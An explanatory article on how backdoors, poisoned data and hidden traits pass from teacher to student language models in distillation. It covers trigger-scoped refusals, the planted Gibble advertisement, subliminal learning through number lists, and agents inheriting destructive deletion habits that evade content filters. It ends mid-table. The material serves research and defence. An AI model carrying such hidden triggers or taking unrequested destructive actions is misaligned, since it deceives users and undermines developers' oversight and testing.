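# Scoped and broad transfer of unwanted behaviours in model distillation

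## Distillation and the scope of a behaviour

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. With language models, the teacher answers a collection of prompts, and the student trains on the prompts and answers, which together form the distillation set. Developers use distillation to pass on skills such as summarising, translating or writing code, usually to a smaller model. It can also pass on unwanted habits, which may appear on nearly every task or only in one narrow circumstance.

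### Why developers distil

The name "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015). Their paper, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, credits Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the idea. A developer can use enormous computation to train a model, but a product with many users has to answer quickly and with little computation. The developer can therefore train a cumbersome model first and then transfer what it has learned to a small one. In one test, the teacher was a group of ten speech-recognition networks with averaged predictions. A single student network kept more than 80% of the group's gain in accuracy at classifying short frames of audio. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) adapted the method to machine translation, where the output is a whole sentence rather than a single label. Its best student ran ten times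 faster than the teacher with little loss in quality.

Developers still distil models mainly to reduce costs. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Distillation is also used to adapt a model to a specialised field such as the life sciences (Frontier Model Forum, *Issue Brief*, 2026) and to combine several specialist models in one (Song and Zheng, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, 2026). The open model families Qwen3 and Gemma 3 both relied on distillation for their smaller models (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, 2026).

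Many developers distil from a teacher that somebody else trained. A Reuters investigation, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, found that this practice is in mainstream industrial use in China. A former Alibaba engineer told the reporters that it is attractive because the answer to one expensive query to an American model can be reused as training data. Some of this happens without permission. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. With or without permission, these developers generally cannot inspect the data that shaped the teacher, so they have little to examine except the teacher's outputs and the finished student.

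### Text-based and logit-based distillation

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The developer can train the student on the tokens the teacher picked or on the probabilities the teacher computed.

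Text-based distillation uses only the tokens. Let the teacher's answer be the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$, let $c_t$ stand for the prompt plus the answer up to position $t$, and let $p$ be the student's probabilities. Training lowers the loss

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid c_t).$$

Each term is zero when the student gives the teacher's token a probability of one, and grows as that probability falls. This is ordinary fine-tuning on examples the teacher wrote, so anyone who can collect the teacher's answers can do it.

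Logit-based distillation replaces the single chosen token with the teacher's whole distribution $q$ over the vocabulary:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = -\sum_{t} \sum_{a} q(a \mid c_t)\, \log p(a \mid c_t),$$

where $a$ runs over all tokens. As Song and Zheng set out, each position's share of this loss splits into the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which training the student cannot change, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, a measure of mismatch that reaches zero only when the two distributions are equal. The student does best by copying the teacher's probabilities exactly, including the small ones. In exchange the developer needs access to those probabilities and, in this simple form, a vocabulary that both models share. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, records the older names "hard" distillation for training on text and "soft"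 distillation for training on probabilities.

Hinton and colleagues used a picture of a BMW to explain why the small probabilities matter. A good image classifier gives very little probability to "garbage truck", but still many times more than to "carrot". That ratio carries information about how the classifier generalises, which is missing from the correct label alone.

The same holds for an unwanted behaviour. Suppose a teacher has learned to advertise a made-up brand, Gibble, but does so only occasionally. At one point in an answer, only two tokens are possible, and the teacher gives "another" a probability of 0.97 and "Gibble" a probability of 0.03. The student initially gives "Gibble" a probability of 0.001.

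- With text-based distillation, the sampled answer contains "another" 97 times in 100. When it does, the student's loss at that position is about 0.001 (in natural logarithms), and training pushes "Gibble" slightly further down. A developer who reads the answer finds nothing wrong with it.
- With logit-based distillation, the loss at the same position is about 0.208. It would fall to its minimum, about 0.135, if the student raised "Gibble" to 0.03. Training therefore pulls the student towards the advertisement, even though the word appears nowhere in the answer.

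Sampled text does convey the ratio eventually. Over a hundred such positions, "Gibble" should appear about three times, and the chance that it never appears is roughly 5%. More generally, Kim and Rush show that the text loss, averaged over answers sampled from the teacher, equals the loss against the teacher's full distribution over sentences. Their own method, however, kept only the best sentence that a search procedure could find. In their German–English experiments, that sentence held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability. A developer who keeps only top-scoring answers may never collect the 3% case, however large the distillation set grows.

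In practice the two methods overlap, and studies that report "logit-based" results do not all use the same loss. Hinton and colleagues divided the logits by a temperature before converting them to probabilities, which flattens the distribution and gives small probabilities more weight in training. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, mix the text loss with a KL term at temperature 2. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, keep only the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, use a loss with an adjustable second term that penalises the student for favouring tokens the teacher considers improbable. Song and Zheng's survey also covers on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answer and the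 teacher provides guidance throughout. The student then trains on its own text, and the loss can be the same probability-matching one.

### Behaviour rate, breadth and scope

Three examples recur in the literature on unwanted transfer. Chaudhari and colleagues studied a model that inserts an advertisement for the fictitious Gibble brand into otherwise useful answers, such as a summary of a product review. Sumit and colleagues studied a model that gives a fixed refusal to any ordinary request containing the rare string "tq". Dubiński and colleagues studied a model that replies in French when the prompt contains a female name and in English otherwise.

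We can compare such cases by sorting possible prompts into kinds. A kind can be a task, such as product-review summaries, or a condition, such as requests that end in "tq". The behaviour rate $r(x)$ is the share of the model's responses to prompts of kind $x$ that show the unwanted behaviour. Chaudhari and colleagues call this the adversarial response rate.

The measured rate depends on the rule for deciding which responses count. For the advertisement, Chaudhari and colleagues search each response for the word "Gibble", then use another model to discard responses to prompts that were about Gibble. Sumit and colleagues count a refusal only if the response begins with the exact token sequence of the implanted one, so a reworded refusal is not counted. Dubiński and colleagues use a language classifier, then manually read the responses it labels French on prompts that should not have produced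 French. Rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable. Normal models also refuse some requests and answer French questions in French, so $r(x)$ counts as raised only when it exceeds the rate of a comparable model without the implanted behaviour. This baseline is easy to set for an invented brand name, since a model without the implanted behaviour would not normally produce it.

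A behaviour is broad if $r(x)$ is above the baseline on most kinds of input, including tasks that were absent from the distillation set. It is scoped if $r(x)$ is above the baseline on a few kinds of input and at the baseline on the rest. Chaudhari and colleagues use the terms untargeted and targeted propagation, and built the Gibble advertisement in both forms. Telling the two apart requires the rate on each kind of input, because an average over all prompts can hide the difference. In a test suite with twenty equally common tasks, a model that advertises in 4% of its answers on every task has the same average rate as a model that advertises in 80% of its answers on one task and never on the other nineteen.

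Leakage is the appearance of a scoped behaviour outside its intended scope. Where to look for it depends on the scope:

| Scoped behaviour | Inputs on which $r(x)$ should be high | Inputs on which leakage would show |
|---|---|---|
| Gibble advertisement | Product-review summaries | Summaries of other texts; unrelated tasks |
| Fixed refusal | Requests containing "tq" | The same requests with a different odd string, or with none |
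| Reply in French | Prompts with a female name | Prompts with a male name, or with no name |

The advertisement in the first row is scoped by task, and the refusal in the second by a trigger, which is a string or feature of the prompt that switches a behaviour on. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has implanted so that it appears only when its trigger is present. The two kinds of scope need different tests. For scope by task, a tester can list tasks without knowing anything about the attack, collect ordinary prompts for each, and compare how often the behaviour appears. This will reveal the advertisement if the list includes product reviews. There is no similar list of trigger strings to work through, and ordinary prompts almost never contain "tq", so a tester without a candidate trigger can run thousands of them and measure only the baseline rate. A tester who has a candidate can keep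 the request fixed and change only the string, so that any difference in the response must come from the string. The test also has to include wrong strings, because otherwise a model that refuses only on "tq" looks the same as one that refuses on any stray pair of letters.

Triggers that depend on meaning fall in between. A trigger such as a female name covers many different strings, so a tester might well include some by chance. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that produces sexist content only when the user's prompt is openly racist; milder remarks generally don't trigger it. The training data for backdoors like this one paired near-misses, prompts close in meaning to the trigger, with ordinary helpful answers so that the model would learn where the trigger's boundaries lie. A tester can also use near-misses to find where the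 behaviour stops.

### How an unwanted behaviour enters the teacher

Unwanted behaviours can enter a model through poisoned training data. Companies often buy example dialogues for fine-tuning from vendors that employ many remote contractors. Chaudhari and colleagues consider an attacker who gets some of these contractors to submit doctored examples. The attacker has no control over how the company trains the teacher or the student, and does not need to know the design of either model. Subtly slanted answers are harder to catch in review because they are easy to pass off as a matter of style.

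Someone who controls a model's training can implant a behaviour directly. Sumit and colleagues list several techniques from earlier work, including fine-tuning on examples that contain a trigger and editing the model's weights. This is a risk for developers who use a ready-made teacher from a third party.

A behaviour can also arise without an attacker, when a model generalises from its training in a way its developer did not foresee. Mansurov and colleagues cite Betley and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning on the narrow task of writing insecure code produced misaligned conduct across many unrelated topics. In some versions, that conduct appeared only when a trigger was present. The origin of a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to its scope, because a triggered behaviour can arise by accident and an attacker may want a broad one.

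### Why the student's scope can differ

The student trains only on the teacher's answers to the distillation set, so its behaviour on other inputs is an extrapolation. In an early demonstration of how far this can reach, Hinton and colleagues distilled a classifier of handwritten digits after removing every image of a 3 from the student's training examples. At first the student got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test wrong. Most of these errors came from a general bias against answering "3", and only 14 remained once the researchers had corrected it. They used the test results to choose the correction, which makes that figure somewhat optimistic. What the student knew about threes must have come from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. This is useful in a classifier, but it also means that a behaviour such as advertising or refusing could reach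 inputs that the developer never put in the distillation set. In subliminal learning, an extreme case, a trait passes to the student through data whose content is unrelated to it.

The student may also show the behaviour under different conditions from the teacher. Sumit and colleagues point out that a student which refuses on "tq" might have the teacher's association with that string, or might refuse whenever a request has an unusual ending. If the distillation set contains triggered prompts, the student might even have learned the rule from them, independently of the teacher's backdoor. A small student also often lacks the capacity to reproduce the teacher's distribution exactly, and Song and Zheng note that different losses then favour different approximations. The approximation may not preserve the exact condition under which a behaviour appears. It could lose the behaviour, or keep it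 but make the condition less precise.

A distilled student therefore needs its own profile. Let $r_T(x)$ be the teacher's behaviour rate on input $x$ and $r_S(x)$ the student's. The question is how the difference between these rates varies across kinds of input, and which part of the training caused it.

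## Finding the routes by which a behaviour can reach the student

A search for how a student could have picked up a behaviour should start with the teacher's text, because visible examples are the easiest evidence to find. Even if there are none, the student could have picked up the behaviour from traces in text on unrelated subjects, or in the probabilities from which the teacher sampled that text.

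### Visible demonstrations

The simplest route is imitation, in which the teacher's answers show the behaviour and the student learns to copy it. This route depends on how often the teacher shows the behaviour on the distillation prompts, which may be very different from how often it does so on other prompts.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) show that an unwanted behaviour can be plainly visible in a teacher's outputs. Their teacher was an agent, a model that acts by calling tools, for example to read, archive or delete a file. They fine-tuned it on 150 tasks for which deletion was the right answer, then had it write 400 short plans for tasks that never called for deletion. One plan for recording the outcome of an incident review was to delete the review file. A filter for words such as "delete", "purge" and "wipe" removed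 84%, 39% and 68% of the plans in three runs, but at most three plans in 400 from comparison teachers that had learned other tasks. Someone who read a sample of twenty of the biased teacher's plans would almost certainly have noticed the problem.

Detecting rarer behaviours requires reading more answers. If nobody finds an example in $n$ randomly chosen answers, the true rate is below roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Finding none in 3,000 answers therefore gives an upper bound of about 0.1%, so a distillation set of a million answers could still contain about a thousand examples. The bound applies only to the mixture of prompts sampled. A scoped behaviour can be common on one kind of prompt but rare overall, so each kind of prompt needs its own sample.

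A content filter suits this route if its designer knows what to remove. Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to prefer reversible actions, such as archiving a file. On tasks that required deletion, its students chose the reversible action 82.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the original model. The filter checked only for destructive words, so the plans could openly show the preference for reversible actions. The researchers accept that this result may be ordinary imitation.

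### Traces in unrelated text

Removing every visible example does not always remove the behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes every conversation) describing a love of owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They filtered the answers and fine-tuned a copy of the same base model on what remained, without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, this student named the owl more often than before. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) largely follows the same procedure. It discards any answer that contains more than numbers and separators, trains the student on 10,000 valid lists, and asks it 50 differently worded questions 100 times each.

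Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. With the open model Qwen2.5-7B, they found it for only four animals. The same procedure also transferred misaligned behaviour. Traits also transferred through other kinds of data, including code and written-out reasoning.

The effect replicates on open models, but its size varies a great deal from run to run. In Liu, Dong and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), number lists raised a Qwen student's preference for owls from 1.1% to an average of 30.7%, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points. The preference for cats rose only from 1.7% to 6.5%, and a Llama student's preference for whales hardly changed, from 0.5% to 0.6%. Lists from a Qwen teacher with a malicious system prompt gave steadier results. The students answered maliciously 29.5% of the time, with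 a standard deviation of 2.4 points, while the original model never did.

The student may also acquire something slightly different from the teacher's behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers instructed to love cats with teachers instructed to hate them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teacher in 39%, against 8% for the original model, so the topic had transferred without the attitude. The attitude mattered a great deal for the colour crimson, which students of the crimson-loving teacher named as a favourite in 65% of answers, against 3% for students of the crimson-hating teacher. A tester should therefore look for the teacher's topic as well as its exact behaviour.

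A word filter cannot block this route, because the number lists contain no words. However, this kind of transfer usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model, which limits the risk. Liu and colleagues tested this with three model families. Each teacher wrote 40,000 number lists, and each student trained on the 10,000 that should have carried the strongest signal for that student. The table gives the average share of answers that named the owl.

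| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

The same-model pairs have the highest rates, although the Llama pair's 6.8% has a standard deviation of 5.6 points. For malicious answers, the Qwen student reached 45.2% with a Qwen teacher and stayed below 0.5% with either of the other teachers.

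### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues gave an early version of a mathematical argument for expecting transfer between models with the same starting weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) develops it for an image classifier. A teacher with a few extra, untrained outputs learns to recognise handwritten digits. The student is trained only to reproduce those extra outputs on random noise, yet it becomes much better than chance at recognising digits.

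Let $\theta_0$ be the shared weights, and suppose that training moved the teacher to $\theta_0 + d$. Let $f(\theta)$ be the list of a model's outputs on all the distillation prompts. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix that records how fast each of these outputs changes with each weight at $\theta_0$. For a small $d$, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $Jd$. If the student's loss is half the squared difference between the two sets of outputs, its gradient at $\theta_0$ is $-J^\top J d$. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the student's weights by

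$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top J d.$$

To see whether this step goes towards the teacher, take its inner product with $d$:

$$d^\top \Delta = \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta\, \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A square cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. It fails to move the student toward the teacher only if the teacher's training left all the outputs on the distillation prompts unchanged, to first order. The derivation does not depend on the content of the prompts. With the KL loss, the step becomes $\eta\, J^\top F J d$, where $F$ is a covariance matrix computed from the student's token probabilities. Covariance matrices are positive semi-definite, meaning $v^\top F v \geq 0$ for every vector $v$, so this step never points away from the teacher either.

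The shared starting point matters because a student that begins from a different base model will have outputs that differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to the behaviour. The same set of weights may also have a different function in each model, so the direction $d$ has no obvious meaning for the student.

The inequality concerns the weights as a whole, whereas a tester cares about one behaviour on one prompt. Let $b_x$ be a score for that behaviour on prompt $x$, such as the log-odds that the answer contains an advertisement, and let $g_x$ be its gradient at $\theta_0$. The teacher's training changed this score by about $g_x^\top d$. The student's step changes it by

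$$g_x^\top \Delta = \eta\, (J g_x)^\top (J d).$$

The factor $J g_x$ measures how much the gradient at $x$ overlaps with the gradients of the outputs on the distillation prompts. If there is no overlap, the step does not change the behaviour on $x$, however much the teacher changed on $x$.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and $d = (1, 1)$. If its outputs on the distillation prompts depend only on the first weight, with $J = (1 \;\; 0)$, then $\Delta = (\eta, 0)$.

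- A behaviour with gradient $(1, 0)$ rises in the teacher and in the student.
- A behaviour with gradient $(0, 1)$ rises in the teacher and stays where it was in the student.
- A behaviour with gradient $(-1, 2)$ rises in the teacher and falls in the student, even though the student's weights have moved towards the teacher's.

Applying this to scoped behaviours is an untested extrapolation from the mathematics. A teacher that advertises on nearly every task has changed its outputs on most prompts, so $Jd$ should be sizeable for almost any distillation set. A refusal on "tq" may depend on weights that have little effect when the string is absent. On ordinary prompts, $Jd$ would then be close to zero, and so would the overlap with triggered prompts. Unrelated text should therefore transfer broad behaviours more easily than scoped ones. A scoped behaviour should transfer mainly when the distillation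 prompts resemble its scope, and its condition may become less precise, because the student receives only the part of $d$ that affects outputs on those prompts. In the agent study, a teacher trained to delete only after a trigger phrase passed nothing measurable to its students. This is consistent with the extrapolation, but that teacher had also learned its habit less firmly.

Real training differs from this argument in several ways. Text-based distillation takes the same step only on average, because each sampled answer adds noise. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) analyses transfer as the recovery of a direction from noisy observations, and describes how an error that is barely detectable in a single gradient can largely determine where training ends up. Experiments have usually used tens of thousands of examples.

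Language-model training also uses optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step separately for each weight, so the step's inner product with $d$ can in principle be negative. Finally, the teacher in the owl experiment had the same weights as the student and differed only in its system prompt, so the argument applies only if some change to the weights would imitate the prompt's effect.

### Competing explanations

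Researchers still disagree about how a list of numbers can carry a preference for owls. Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed token entanglement, in which raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of an unrelated token such as "087". Schrodi and colleagues (2026) then found that transfer survives when the training data contain no entangled tokens. They traced the signal to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would generate different next tokens. According to Amjith and colleagues' summary, hiding these positions from the student removed most of the transfer.

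Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, examined the models' internal activations instead. A steering vector is a fixed direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They averaged the change that the system prompt makes to the teacher's activations and treated the result as a steering vector. Students trained on the teacher's numbers developed a closely aligned vector, whereas alignment in a control student stayed around 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the corresponding change in the finished student removed only somewhat more than half of the behaviour, so the vector does not fully explain it.

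This account helps fill the gap left by the first-order argument: if a system prompt acts much like a constant vector, a small change of weights could imitate it. It also explains why some traits fail to transfer. In tests with 16 animals, the four that direct steering could not induce in Qwen (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) did not transfer either. Across model families, a vector from one model poorly predicted the numbers another model had written, which is consistent with the shared-base condition.

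Liu and colleagues measure how much more probable an answer is under the teacher's biased prompt than under neutral ones, and call the difference in log-probability the preference gap. Averaged over the teacher's own answers, this gap equals a KL divergence, so it is positive whenever the prompt changes what the teacher writes. Over the course of training, small pushes on the student in the same direction accumulate as drift. A single example's gap correlated only weakly with its immediate effect on the student (0.05 to 0.27). When they sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each, the correlation with total drift after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85. The rise partly reflects averaging within groups, but it suggests that no small set of examples is responsible. Holding the drift near zero during training cut the Qwen student's owl preference from 30.7% to 1.7%, which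 is stronger evidence that the drift matters than any correlation.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect depends on training with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes the model's weights and trains small additional matrices. The rank of these matrices sets how complex a change they can make. Transfer of a cat preference peaked at rank 8 and transfer of an owl preference at rank 64. Transfer weakened above those ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in any of three models.

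These accounts are largely compatible. The work on divergence tokens describes where the signal is in the data, and the work on the steering vector describes what the student learns from it. The drift account explains how the change builds up, and the LoRA results show which settings make it large enough to see. Some results also support each other. At ranks below 64, the strongest single component of the LoRA matrices reproduced most of the effect, as expected if the student had learned one main direction. Liu and colleagues' Llama student drifted a long way towards whales while its answers barely changed, much as Blank and colleagues predict when a model represents a trait too weakly for the vector to express it.

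The word "artifact" is too strong, however. Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning in small image classifiers without low-rank training, and Blank and colleagues found that full fine-tuning still passes on steering vectors, though more weakly and less consistently. The strongest early results cannot settle the question because they relied on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how it works. The reports also conflict. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer with Llama 3.1, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 17.8% for owls, with a standard deviation larger than the average. A developer who trains every weight of the student has some reason to expect less of this kind of transfer, but the evidence comes mostly from experiments on animal preferences.

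Nief and colleagues' most useful finding for a tester is that a transferred preference can depend on the system prompt. One student learned from number lists under a system prompt that named it as ChatGPT. Under that same prompt, 97.9% of its answers about animals contained "wolf", compared with 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. The training prompt had accidentally become a trigger, so a preference that would look broad in one test could be invisible in another. A tester should at least repeat each test with the system prompt from the student's training and with the one it will run under.

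None of these explanations gives much reason to expect filtering by content to work. Someone inspecting the lists would see only numbers unless they had a teacher without the trait, which is needed to locate the divergence tokens, or a guess at what the trait is, which is needed to calculate the preference gap.

### Unsafe habits in filtered agent plans

Owl preferences are harmless, and number lists are rare in real distillation sets. Dang and colleagues' experiment with agents is closer to practice. They filtered the plans of a deletion-prone teacher and trained students on the rest. The teacher and students started from the same Llama 8B model. The students were then given 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where either a destructive or a milder action would be acceptable. They chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of 1,500 trials, compared with 1.2% for the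 original model. The rates for the three training runs were 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%, so a developer who trained only one student could have seen a much smaller or larger effect than the average.

Part of that rise did not come from the teacher's deletion habit. Students of a teacher that had learned random harmless tasks chose a destructive action in 16.4% of trials. Students of a teacher that had learned the same tasks in the same format, but with reversible actions, did so in 6.9%. The teachers' short plans apparently taught all of these students to commit to an action at once. In a second test, the agents could investigate freely before acting and saw the results of their commands. Both comparison students then chose destructive actions in only about 5% of trials, close to the original model's 3.2%, while the student of the deletion-prone teacher still did so in 24.9%. The remaining gap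 of 20 points is the better estimate of the effect of the teacher's habit.

A stricter filter did not help. A language model told to flag anything that even hinted at disposal removed one of 1,200 plans, and the average rate after retraining was 41.8%, no lower than before. Filtering may also pass on information about the teacher's habit. The original filter removed many of the deletion-prone teacher's plans and almost none of the comparison teachers', so the habit affected which prompts survived. The selection can therefore reflect the bias even if every remaining plan is harmless. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, and in larger models the habit transferred even though the filter kept most of the plans. Still, developers should record how much a filter removes and from which prompts, because a high removal rate is itself a warning about the teacher.

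When the instructions forbade destruction, students took destructive actions in only 0 to 3% of trials in nearly every condition. A safety test that used only explicit prohibitions would therefore have missed most of the change in behaviour, which appeared when the instructions left the choice to the student.

These experiments also make using a different base model look less protective. With a Llama teacher and a Qwen student, the rate of destructive choices rose from 16.2% to 25.5%. The Qwen student had no format-matched comparison, so that rise could be a generic effect of training on short plans. But in a small test with 20 tasks, a Qwen student picked up another Llama teacher's habit of using one particular file-permission command first, going from 0% of the time to 45%. Plans contain far more recognisable structure than number lists, and some of it may mean the same thing to both models.

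### How much of a teacher's fault the student inherits

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's fault passes to its student. They used a steering vector to weaken a teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests by controlled amounts, and had it answer 1,000 harmless prompts at each steering strength. They then trained a separate student on each set of answers, using the same base model as the teacher. They trained a control student on the unsteered teacher's answers to the same prompts.

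The researchers then put 100 harmful requests to every model and counted the unsafe responses. Their transfer ratio divides the student's deterioration by the teacher's:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's unsafe rate} - \text{control student's unsafe rate}}{\text{steered teacher's unsafe rate} - \text{unsteered teacher's unsafe rate}}.$$

A ratio of 0 means that the student inherited none of the damage, and a ratio of 1 that it inherited all of it.

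| Steering strength | None | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 teacher, unsafe rate | 1% | 14% | 45% | 94% | 97% |
| Llama-2 student, unsafe rate | 2% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 33% |
| Llama-2, $\tau$ | – | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 teacher, unsafe rate | 4% | 23% | 59% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 student, unsafe rate | 6% | 12% | 25% | 41% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5, $\tau$ | – | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

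The Qwen students became steadily less safe as their teacher did. The Llama students stayed safe until the teacher was answering almost every harmful request, and König and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's safety training resists small pushes. That may be right, but they trained only one student at each steering strength, and the agent study shows how misleading a single run can be. They also did not steer along a random direction for comparison, so other damage to the teacher might have had a similar effect.

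Even so, the table shows that a teacher's safety is an unreliable guide to its student's. A teacher that complied with about half of the harmful requests produced a nearly safe student in one family and a clearly unsafe one in the other. Filtering the prompts could not have prevented the transfer, since they were all harmless. The answers may have visibly changed in tone, but a filter for harmful content would have been unlikely to remove them.

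### The teacher's probabilities

As the Gibble example showed, logit-based distillation can pass on an advertisement through answers that never mention the brand. It can also pass on traits unrelated to the prompts. Amjith and colleagues note that subliminal learning occurs both with sampled text and with the teacher's full next-token distribution. In terms of the first-order argument, the full distribution gives the student the teacher's shift in outputs directly, without sampling noise.

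Content filtering is weakest here because every answer the filter keeps still carries the teacher's probabilities. An investigator has to examine those probabilities, for example by running a trusted model without the behaviour on the same text and listing the tokens to which the teacher consistently gives more probability. A brand name should stand out in this list, but a preference for owls that shows only as slight changes in the probabilities of digits would not be apparent to someone who did not already suspect it.

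### Scores from a judge

A model can also influence a student without supplying any text. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the student writes several answers to each prompt, a judge model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had students write lists of invented syllables or numbers, and gave the judge a preference for one animal. They tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals. In 17 of them, the student's preference moved detectably towards the judge's animal. When they removed only the part of the score that differed between judges with different favourites, the transfer disappeared.

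The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and often barely changed the student's actual choices. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of another model family. Since the student writes all of its own training text, there are no teacher answers to filter, and investigators should treat every model that scored or selected the training data as a possible source.

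## Measuring how far a behaviour spreads across tasks

To find out where a behaviour will appear, a tester has to run the student on many tasks and measure the behaviour rate on each, because knowing how the behaviour could have reached the student is not enough. Chaudhari and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of this kind, using the Gibble advertisement. In one version of their experiment, the advertisement spread to tasks that neither model had trained on, while in the other it stayed on a single task.

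### Which tasks and which models to test

A tester should first sort the prompts in the distillation set by task, since these are the tasks the student learned from the teacher. Each task then needs some prompts that the student did not train on.

The tester also needs tasks from outside the distillation set. *Imprinting* (2026) describes students that acquired a teacher's harm-accepting disposition from distillation data that contained no harmful requests or refusals. Test prompts modelled on that data would also have contained no harmful requests, so they would not have tested for this disposition.

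A random sample of unseen tasks will usually miss those closely related to a suspect task. Chaudhari and colleagues drew their tasks from Super-Natural Instructions, a public collection of 1,616 language tasks. A random sample of 50 would have about a 3% chance of including any particular task. Suppose a student advertises in summaries of product reviews, and the habit spreads only to summaries of film reviews. The sample would probably contain neither task, so the test would not detect the advertising. The tester should therefore add closely related tasks by hand, some with the same format as the suspect task and some with the same subject.

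Each prompt should go to four models: the teacher, the student and a clean counterpart of each. The clean teacher has the same training without the examples that implanted the behaviour, and the clean student learns from the clean teacher's answers to the same prompts. For a group of tasks $G$, let $r_T(G)$ and $r_S(G)$ be the average behaviour rates of the teacher and student, and let $r_T^0(G)$ and $r_S^0(G)$ be those of their clean counterparts. The excess rates are

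$$e_T(G) = r_T(G) - r_T^0(G), \qquad e_S(G) = r_S(G) - r_S^0(G).$$

The student amplifies the behaviour on $G$ if $e_S(G)$ is larger than $e_T(G)$. The correction matters for behaviours that ordinary models also show, because distillation alone can change their rate. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), a study of how stereotypes pass through harmless-looking text, fine-tuning on text from an unaltered teacher consistently reduced the measured bias. Comparing a student only with its starting model would therefore have underestimated the effect of a biased teacher.

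The same study needed separate controls to distinguish a scoped increase from a general one. Creative writing from an ordinary teacher barely changed the bias score. A misaligned teacher with no instruction to be biased raised it by 4.70, but the increase was diffuse. The paper attributes about 78% of the increase in the targeted bias to the instruction to produce it.

Developers who distil somebody else's model have no version of the teacher that lacks the suspect behaviour. They can train a comparison student on another model's answers to the same prompts, but the two teachers will differ in many other ways too.

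The tester should report the rate for each task as well as the group average. The precision of the average depends on how the behaviour is spread across tasks. Suppose a student model advertises in 33% of its answers across 50 unseen tasks, with ten prompts per task. If it advertises in a third of its answers on every task, the standard error of the average is about 2 percentage points. If it advertises in every answer on a third of the tasks and in none on the rest, the standard error is nearly 7 points, because further prompts from the same task add almost no new information.

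### One advertisement in two versions

Chaudhari and colleagues mainly used two open models from Google, with Gemma2-9B as the teacher and the smaller Gemma2-2B as the student. They trained the teacher on 10,000 examples, 500 from each of 20 tasks. They doctored a few of these examples so that the answer dealt with the prompt but also recommended a Gibble product in natural-looking wording. They then trained the student on the teacher's answers to 5,000 prompts, 500 from each of ten different tasks.

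The researchers tested the broad version, untargeted propagation, with 50 doctored examples, or 0.5% of the teacher's training set, using prompts from a variety of the student's tasks. They tested the scoped version, targeted propagation, with 25 examples, all summaries of product reviews. They measured each rate on 500 test prompts and averaged the results over three runs. The unseen tasks were 50 randomly chosen tasks that neither model had trained on.

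| Version | Tasks tested | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Tasks in the distillation set | 69.2% | 73.6% |
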